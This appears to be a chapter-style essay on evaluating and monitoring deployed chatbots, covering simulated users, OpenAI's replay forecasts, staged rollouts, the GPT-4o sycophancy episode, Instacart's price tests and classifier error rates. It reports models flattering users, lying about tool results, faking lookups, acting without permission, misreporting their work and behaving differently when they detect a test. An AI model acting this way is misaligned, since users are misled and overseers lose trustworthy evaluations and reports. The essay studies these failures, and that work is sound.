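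Testers who think like attackers can also miss failures that occur in ordinary use. OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025 without running tests that would have caught the flattery. Most of the users it flattered were just chatting.

### Simulated users

Some faults appear only after many turns, such as the weakening of the toys' filters as a conversation went on. To test for these without recruiting people, a developer can have one language model play the user and another play the product. The developer gives the simulated user a character and a goal, and a grader marks the whole conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes mental-health tests of this kind, with simulated users that push the model towards bad answers.

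A simulated user may not stay in character. *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of how chatbots should respond to health misinformation, gave simulated users different levels of health knowledge and commitment to false beliefs. Three human annotators rated how well the simulated users matched their assigned characters. The average rating was 3.87, and 76% of samples scored 4 or 5, though many of those were judged largely rather than perfectly in character.

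That is a respectable score for imitating people, but an annotator can only judge whether a conversation looks plausible. Researchers have to give simulated users and real people the same task to learn whether the simulated users predict what real people will do.

### Putting people in front of the chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues made that comparison at the University of Oxford and published it in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

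The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to respond to one or two scenarios as if they were the patient. They randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+), and a control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

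When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these people did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

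In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, well below what the models managed alone. Some people had left out information the model needed. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that gave only part of the necessary information, and in only seven of those did the user add symptoms later.

When people chose their final answers, they were only slightly better at picking out the models' good suggestions than if they had chosen at random. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were right, compared with 38.7% of the conditions people finally wrote down. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got the correct advice to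 seek emergency care.

A company would not have found this problem with either of the cheaper tests. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

The researchers also replaced the volunteers with simulated patients and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the volunteers did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never, whereas the volunteers' choices varied. The volunteers were no better at naming conditions in the scenarios where the simulated patients did well. A company that relied on the simulation would have overrated its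 product and worked on the wrong scenarios.

The study has limits. The volunteers had no symptoms and nothing at stake, and a person in real pain may describe it better, or may panic. The researchers also collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger than the ones they tested.

Stronger models may not be enough if patients still leave things out. Doctors deal with this by asking questions, and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study that shows how much this helps. In 66 of 80 new patients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history alone matched their final diagnosis. The 2026 researchers tested whether models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude ask key questions before giving advice, with and without a short instruction about how to handle a first contact. After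 the Oxford results, that is the right behaviour to test. But like the March 2026 tests of urgency, this one didn't involve members of the public, so it can't show whether people now do better with a chatbot than with a search engine.

A company with millions of users can afford to run trials with people. Bean and colleagues paid their volunteers £2.25 each, about £2,900 for everyone in the final sample, though staff time must have cost far more. But such trials provide little information about rare events. If 600 responses included no disasters, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200, by the rule of three.

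For medical products, Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest moving on to silent trials and then to small pilots. In a silent trial, the system runs alongside ordinary work but nobody acts on its output.

### Replaying past conversations

A company that already has a product in use can test its next version on real user messages. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduced a five-step method of this kind, called Deployment Simulation.

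1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. OpenAI fixes a set of marking instructions for each behaviour it wants to track. A grading model applies them, and the share of replies it flags becomes the forecast.
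5. After release, OpenAI applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Developers can simulate a model's deployment before release to forecast how often it will produce unwanted behaviour. Nobody has to invent prompts or guess what users will ask, and the forecast can be publicly shown to be wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours, ranging from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 7.

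For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's set of hard prompts, which had caused errors in earlier models, predicted it 54% of the time.

The percentages stand for 12 and 7 correct calls out of 13, so that comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model failed any of the hard prompts in that category, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Among the 14 smaller changes, replay got the direction right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, which is not much better than chance.

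A company can also simply assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no more accurate on average. It was more accurate on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially and on only three of the nine that stayed about the same, but a company can't know beforehand which behaviours will change.

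The table shows some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

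The forecast for lying about tools was impressive, because the rate tripled and replay had predicted the increase. The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. This was 21 times as common as replay had predicted, whereas assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. The miss on emotional reliance was smaller but matters more to the public. Replay predicted that the chatbot would encourage unhealthy dependence on itself slightly less often, but it did so about two and a half times as often.

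Williams and colleagues report that they registered forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. About six weeks later, they improved the method and replaced the forecasts, before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing replay with. Both mistakes had made replay look better than it should have.

Forecasts can be wrong because the replay differs from the live product, for example in how web search behaves, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these errors, the researchers first replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. People had sent these messages to GPT-5.4 itself, so differences between the replay and the real conversations pointed to the artificial setting. The researchers then replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and compared the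 two replays, which showed the effect of using old messages.

The artificial setting caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging for OpenAI, because making a replay more faithful is easier than predicting what people will want next month. By July 2026, when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was down to a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI had changed the method so much that it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. Being able to check forecasts afterwards is one of the main advantages of replay, so OpenAI should make sure it can do this next time.

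Replay also can't detect very rare behaviour. OpenAI says the lowest rate it could detect in its experiments was about one in 200,000 messages, which would still mean about 500 cases in 100 million messages. OpenAI therefore treats replay as an addition to red-teaming.

The main study's sample also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and every outside product that runs on OpenAI's models. A talking bear is one such product. Its maker could replay the bear's own conversations, but only by keeping records of what children said to the bear.

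Products that act for their users are harder to replay, because a company can't let an unreleased model send real emails or change real files just to see what happens. For coding tasks, OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation and the code as it stood at the time. A judging model, shown a real session and a simulated one, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator worked without that information, the figure was 11.6%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, Sol. Those tasks came from OpenAI's own employees, so a shopping assistant for the public would need its own test.

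Consumer groups and other outsiders can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can make a useful start with WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them in return for free chatbot access. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in real use, they were right 63.9% of the time.

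Outside testers usually can't read a model's reasoning, the working it writes out before it replies. OpenAI's graders relied on that reasoning to judge behaviours such as fabricating facts. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error on those behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

WildChat's age is a bigger problem. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found much larger errors for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, which rarely appear in WildChat. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. They also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. The judge was an OpenAI model, which they acknowledge may have been biased towards other OpenAI models, and the second judge they tried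 was also from OpenAI.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All these tests rely on the system behaving the same way after release. That assumption is safe for a kettle but less safe for a language model. The model's training data includes a great deal of writing about how language models are tested, and a test often looks nothing like a normal conversation, so the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

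Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by showing it records of its own work and asking which each came from. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The main clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests seem to have been pupils asking for help with school assignments, which contain the same kind of question.

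A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 62% to 76% of samples from tests designed to tempt it into scheming or cheating, compared with 0.12% of samples from real conversations. In an example OpenAI published from another test, a model writes about wanting to pass and about the grade it will get.

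A model that notices a test may behave as it would have anyway, or it may be careful only because it thinks it is being tested. The tester sees the same good behaviour in both cases. Williams and colleagues found signs that this is a practical problem. The programs they used to read the model's reasoning classified its decisions as influenced by thoughts about being tested more often in those tests than in replayed conversations.

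Counting a model's thoughts about being tested works only if the model writes them down. A falling count could mean that the model detects tests less often, or that it no longer writes about them. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a low count is less reassuring for Astra than for Sol.

Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested, because the user's side is real. Replay helps least with the most important situations, such as a chance to disable a safety control, because they rarely come up in ordinary chats. Testers have to invent these situations, and can make them more convincing by using real documents and tools and avoiding anything that looks like an exam.

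## Releasing in stages and experimenting on live users

Replaying old conversations with a new model can show what it would have written, but not how people would have reacted. To learn that, a company has to let some people use the model. It can limit the risk by releasing the model to more users in stages, and it can learn more by keeping a comparable group on the old version.

| Stage | Who gets the new version | What the company can learn |
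|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody | Crashes, delays, and how often the old and new systems disagree |
| Small release | Perhaps 1% of users | Serious faults and early complaints |
| A/B test | A randomly chosen group | How the versions differ on the chosen measures |
| Wider rollout | Perhaps 10%, then 50%, then everyone | Problems that appear with more traffic and more kinds of user |
| Long-term comparison | Everyone except a small random group | Effects that take months to appear |

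In silent running, the new system receives copies of real requests but nobody acts on its answers, as in a silent trial of a medical product. This suits systems that make single decisions, such as screening card payments for fraud. It works less well for a chatbot, because the user's second message responds to the old chatbot's first reply rather than the new one's.

Companies often start a small release with staff or volunteers, who are good at reporting faults but are not typical users. An A/B test has to assign users at random, because if a company compared volunteers with everyone else, it couldn't tell whether a difference came from the new version or from the sort of person who volunteers. In the wider rollout, the company has to pause at each step long enough for problems to surface before more users get the new version.

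Companies have most reason to skip the long-term group, because it requires them to maintain two versions for months. They also have to end the comparison early if the old version turns out to be dangerous. But without it, a company can't separate the slow effects of its product from the effects of everything else that changed in the same months.

### What to settle before the test

The company should choose one main measure in advance, for the same reason it should name the groups it cares about in advance. It should set its guardrail measures and their limits at the same time.

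If a team compares two identical versions, checks the results five times at equal intervals, and plans to stop as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level, its chance of a false alarm is about 14%, not 5%. A team that wants to check early can require stronger evidence at each check. Being stricter about stopping for success than for harm is sensible, because a false alarm about harm usually causes only a delay.

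Finally, somebody has to decide whether to launch, and the company should agree beforehand what happens if the evidence conflicts. A team that has spent months on an update will find it hard to judge a bad result fairly when it arrives the day before launch.

### How many users a test needs

Suppose a harm affects a share p₁ of users on the old version and p₂ on the new one, with n users in each group. The difference between the two observed rates varies by chance, with a standard error (its typical size of chance variation) of

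√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference must be a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

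If the harm rises from 0.10% to 0.12% of users, then

n = 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.001199) / 0.0002² ≈ 431,000.

The company needs about 431,000 users in each group, or 862,000 in all. It would expect about 431 cases on the old version and 517 on the new one. Each user has to be a different person, since repeated conversations with one person are not independent.

Among 500 million users, an increase of 0.02 percentage points in the rate of harm means 100,000 more people harmed. A large chatbot company can easily run a test big enough to detect an increase that small. A toymaker that has sold 20,000 talking bears has too few users for such a test and must rely on other checks for rare harms.

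If a smaller test had 10,000 users in each group and found identical rates of 0.10%, the true rate on the new version could still be nearly double that on the old one. A company that reports "no increase" should therefore report how large an increase its test could have missed.

### What a large test can miss

Even a test on millions of users can miss an effect that takes longer to appear than the test lasts, as happened when Facebook removed its ranking terms against clickbait. It can also miss harm to people outside the test. If a chatbot encourages a man's anger at his wife, he may give it a thumbs-up, and the company has no data from her.

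An average can also hide who is harmed. The rise from 0.10% to 0.12% could come entirely from 1% of users, whose risk doubled from 2% to 4% while nothing changed for anyone else. By the same formula, a company that could identify those vulnerable users would need only about 1,140 of them in each group, as many as it would find among 114,000 users. But identifying them might mean inferring from private conversations who is mentally ill, so the smaller test would intrude more on users' privacy.

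The company can also fail to measure the harm at all, as happened with GPT-4o. Its developer published an unusually detailed account of the failure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. To make such an update, OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory.

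Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI initially thought that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Memory also added to the flattery in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

The offline evaluations looked good, including most of those for behaviour. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of the release process.

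The A/B test was a particularly weak check on this fault. OpenAI judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that counts them. Testing on more users would not have corrected this bias and would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, which it called a "vibe check". Some of them said the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less flattering account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate, known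 internally as HH, too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Four said users in the A/B test had been more likely to return to HH each day.

OpenAI released the ChatGPT update because its metrics were good, despite testers' unease. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. Over the weekend, users complained of absurd flattery. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

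By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation that week and the longer one on 2 May. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and put the number of weekly users at 500 million.

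A slower rollout might have helped considerably. Releasing the update to 5% of those users would have reached 25 million people, enough to produce plenty of complaints that OpenAI could have noticed if it was looking for them. Instead, OpenAI went from a small test to all users in about a day and found out what was wrong over the weekend.

The rollback didn't fully solve the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. Going further back would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A rollback plan should therefore name a version the company would be content to keep in use, which may not be the most recent one.

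In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) argued that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B results outweigh the vibe checks. This is persuasive for April 2025, but giving a few experts a permanent veto would be a poor rule, because they might dislike a change that benefits most users. A better rule would be to delay a launch when experienced testers object, until somebody has measured what they are objecting to. OpenAI could have graded a sample of replies from the A/B test for flattery, which is roughly what it did with its next major model.

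### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised on 2 May to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, check models more thoroughly against its Model Spec, and announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. In some cases, it planned to add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try a model early.

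The promise about sycophancy has the clearest follow-up. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies was 69% less prevalent for free users and 75% less prevalent for paying users. OpenAI had therefore added the missing measure to both its offline and live tests.

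Developers could repeat the original mistake with a better measure. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on that system card, accepts that making obvious flattery subtler is a large improvement for now, but warns that training against the flattery people notice may eventually teach a model to flatter them unnoticed. If similar graders produce the training signal and the test score, the test won't reveal this.

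Tests for emotional reliance took longer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from October, introduced test sets for emotional reliance and for signs of psychosis or mania. Neither existed when GPT-5 launched in August. On these tests, the mid-August version gave acceptable replies in 50.7% of the emotional-reliance cases and 27.3% of the mental-health ones. The October update scored 97.6% and 92.6%. The prompts were again deliberately difficult, but five months after its promise OpenAI was still finding large gaps in its tests.

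The strongest evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch came in September 2026. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled a model due in October. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, discussed the decision with the newspaper. The report doesn't show whether OpenAI would cancel a model that users liked and only its testers distrusted, the situation it faced in April 2025.

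OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 was closer to that situation. In OpenAI's test of long conversations about self-harm with simulated users, 9.9% of the new model's replies broke the company's rules, up from 3.3% for the previous ChatGPT model. OpenAI explained that it had seen no increase in bad responses during live experiments and would investigate the disagreement. Releasing the model may have been right, because the simulated users were designed to provoke failures. However, OpenAI gave no figures for the live experiments alongside that explanation, so outsiders can't tell how large an increase the experiments could have detected. It did at least publish the bad result, as it had promised to do with known limitations.

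The same August report covers emotional reliance but has no separate section on sycophancy. Commercial pressure also remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and shared a link to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

### Instacart's price tests

OpenAI's A/B test compared versions of a chatbot, but companies can also experiment with prices. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, bought the pricing-software firm Eversight in 2022. In 2023 it began offering retailers price tests on individual items, according to Carroll in Quartz. It advertised the software as using AI to find better prices, and told retailers that shoppers were "not aware that they're in an experiment".

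Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank, investigated the tests with the consumer group Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union. Its report, *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), describes five sessions in September 2025 in which volunteers filled identical baskets from the same store at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. Of the 437 people who sent in data, 193 provided complete and correct records.

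About 74% of the items had more than one price, and their highest and lowest prices differed by 13% on average and by as much as 23%. One Safeway store in Washington, D.C., listed the same dozen eggs at five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. The total price of a basket differed by about 7% on average. A smaller check in November, with 88 volunteers, found signs of similar tests at four other retailers, including Costco and Kroger.

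The researchers found no statistically meaningful links between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart. This fits Instacart's statement that it assigned shoppers at random, though 193 volunteers across five stores are too few to rule out small differences.

The investigators applied the 7% gap to Instacart's own figure of $17,424 for a year's groceries and estimated that a household of four could face a "cost swing" of about $1,200 a year. Instacart objected that they had extrapolated from short-term random tests on an unusual basket to a whole year. The company is right that $1,200 isn't a typical loss. A family would lose that much only if it kept getting the highest prices and would otherwise have got the lowest. Random assignment would sometimes give it lower prices than before.

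Instacart's claim that retailers control their own prices was less convincing for Target. Target told the investigators that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged copying Target's public prices, adding a charge, and testing how large that charge should be.

Instacart ended all tests of item prices on 22 December 2025, a decision also reported in Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). It said the tests had fallen short of some customers' expectations. The company still lets retailers and food brands test promotions and discounts, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart had told the investigators that brands may use behavioural data to choose these offers. The company therefore stopped the tests it described as random but kept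 a kind that can be personalised.

In October 2026 the FTC opened an inquiry into personalised prices and pay, and ordered nine companies, including Instacart, to provide information (FTC, 2026). Instacart replied that it doesn't use consumers' personal information to set prices (Durbin, 2026, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*).

### Whether customers should have to agree

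Instacart's shoppers had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and hardly any could have known about it. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer argued in a letter to the FTC that consumers deserve to know when a company puts them into a pricing test, and he asked for a prominent label on the screen.

Companies can answer that any change with unknown effects is an experiment on customers, whether or not anyone measures the result. OpenAI, for example, released a more flattering chatbot to hundreds of millions of people without asking whether they wanted it. An A/B test exposes fewer people than a full release and makes harm easier to notice. If the law required consent only for randomised tests, companies would have a reason to skip the test and release the change to everyone.

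That argument works when the company could defend giving either version to everybody. It doesn't justify giving people a chatbot the company believes is dangerous to measure the danger. Instacart's tests meet this condition fairly easily, since a shop may normally charge all its customers $4.79 for eggs.

The secrecy is harder to defend. When a shop raises a price for everyone, customers can see the new price, compare it with another shop's and leave. A shopper in a hidden test can't know that the person next to them is being offered the same eggs for less. The benefits to shoppers were also uncertain. Instacart said the tests helped retailers decide where to cut prices for everyone, but it also advertised that Eversight could raise the profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%.

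Retailers could learn much the same thing by changing prices for a whole store at a time, so that everyone shopping there sees the same price. Instacart still allows prices to vary between stores. Such a test needs more stores or more time, because stores differ in many other ways, but that seems worthwhile to let shoppers compare prices.

Asking for consent before every minor A/B test would be impractical, and the people who agreed might differ from those who refused. A company can still tell users plainly that it runs experiments, let them opt out, and publish what it learns. It should ask for explicit consent when a test could seriously harm someone or deliberately works against the participants' interests. If the users are children, as with a talking bear, it has to ask their parents.

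## Monitoring behaviour in everyday use

Once everyone has the new version of a product, the company no longer has a comparison group, but it has many more conversations to learn from than it had in any test. There are far too many for people to read, so monitoring means searching for the few that matter and noticing when those become more or less common.

Companies that monitor their products usually find only the problems they look for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that while disturbing conversations were spreading on ChatGPT, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They were not yet looking for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how common such conversations were.

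### From a log to an alarm

Monitoring starts with a log, a stored record of what users typed and what the system replied. The log also needs the date and the exact version of the model and its instructions, or nobody can tell whether a rise in bad replies began with an update. A company that deletes its logs after a few weeks protects its users' privacy, but it can't compare the system's replies with those from a year earlier.

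The company then decides which records to examine. A random sample shows how common a problem is. A sample of conversations that ended in a complaint turns up more examples for the same effort, but it can't show how common the problem is. If the company samples conversations rather than users, someone who talks to the chatbot 40 times a day counts 40 times as much as someone who talks to it once a day.

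*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to search for faults that nobody has named yet. An OpenAI model looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then judges whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the company's Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows when the request was ambiguous, and the user lost all their data. In another, it told someone who had just felt a strong earthquake that there was no evidence of one in their area. Because the search depends on users becoming unhappy, it is poorly suited to finding flattery.

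A company can check every conversation for problems it has already identified by running a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that when ChatGPT's classifiers and other automated tools flag a user who may be planning violence, trained reviewers read the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation. They can dismiss the case, escalate it for a deeper investigation or ban the user, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a notice if the system and the reviewers detect possible acute distress.

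The main limit on monitoring is the number of reviewers. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that handles threats to others, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group with millions of messages to search could not keep up.

Outsiders can't easily judge the results. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for the number of referrals. The number could reflect careful selection or a great many missed cases. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many cases the reviewers examined and how many referrals turned out to be justified. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

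Outsiders can test alerts to parents without seeing any logs. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) adds that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Some of the 450 prompts may not have called for an alert, so the two alerts don't give a miss rate. But a parent who had linked the accounts to hear about these subjects would reasonably have expected an alert.

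A company can also set an alarm on a rate instead of a person. Suppose it checks 100,000 random conversations a day and its classifier normally flags 400. Chance alone typically moves that count up or down by about 20, so an alarm set at 460 would go off by accident about once in two years. The company should compare each day with the launch period as well as with the day before, because a problem that grows by 1% a day adds only about four flags from one day to the next but doubles in ten weeks.

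When a monitor detects an anomaly, a named person should have to respond by a deadline and be allowed to pause a rollout without asking anyone else. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was after an anomaly had been detected.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 0.15% of a chatbot's weekly users show explicit signs of planning suicide. A classifier flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.5% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, it would produce these results:

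| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning suicide | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Everyone else | 4,993 | 993,507 | 998,500 |
| Total | 6,343 | 993,657 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 6,343 flags, or about 21%, are correct. The classifier wrongly flags just one in 200 users who are not planning suicide, but there are 666 such users for every one who is, so the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones.

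For a service with 800 million weekly users, this classifier would produce about five million flags a week. If each flag took two minutes to review, the company would need about 4,200 full-time reviewers. A stricter classifier that caught 60% of true cases and cleared 99.99% of other users would flag only about 1,000 people per million, and 90% of those flags would be right. But it would miss 600 of the 1,500 people in every million who are planning suicide, four times as many as the original classifier.

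The right threshold for flagging a conversation depends on what happens after the flag. Showing a helpline number to a novelist who is researching a suicide scene does little harm, so a chatbot can do it on weak evidence. Sending the police to the novelist's home requires much stronger evidence.

The same errors distort estimates of how common a problem is. If the company simply reported the share of users flagged, 0.63%, its estimate would be more than four times too high. To correct it, let π be the true prevalence, s the sensitivity, c the specificity and q the share flagged. The flags consist of true cases that the classifier catches and other users whom it wrongly flags:

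q = πs + (1 − π)(1 − c).

Solving for π gives

π = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

With q = 0.634%, s = 90% and c = 99.5%, the formula returns the true value, 0.15%. But the company has to know the specificity, c, almost exactly. If it assumes 99.6% instead of 99.5%, the estimate rises to about 0.26%. If it assumes 99.4%, the estimate falls to 0.04%, and at 99.3% it is below zero, which is impossible. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the company assumes that the classifier catches 80% of cases instead of 90%, the estimate rises only to 0.17%.

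To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, reviewers would have to check about 19,000 users who are not planning suicide, and even then any estimate from 0.04% to 0.26% would remain possible.

A company can avoid part of the problem by having people check a random sample of the flags. If 21% are right, then at least 0.135% of all users are true cases, whatever the specificity. The company still has to add the cases the classifier missed. In this example, only one in 6,600 unflagged users is a missed case, so reviewers would have to read a great many harmless conversations to find a few.

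### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

OpenAI published estimates of this kind in October 2025, while it was facing lawsuits over teenage suicides. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three categories and the improvements OpenAI claimed for an updated GPT-5. The table shows the reductions in replies that did not fully meet OpenAI's standards.

| Category | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in real use | Fall as graded by clinicians |
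|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) | 65% | 52% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 42% |

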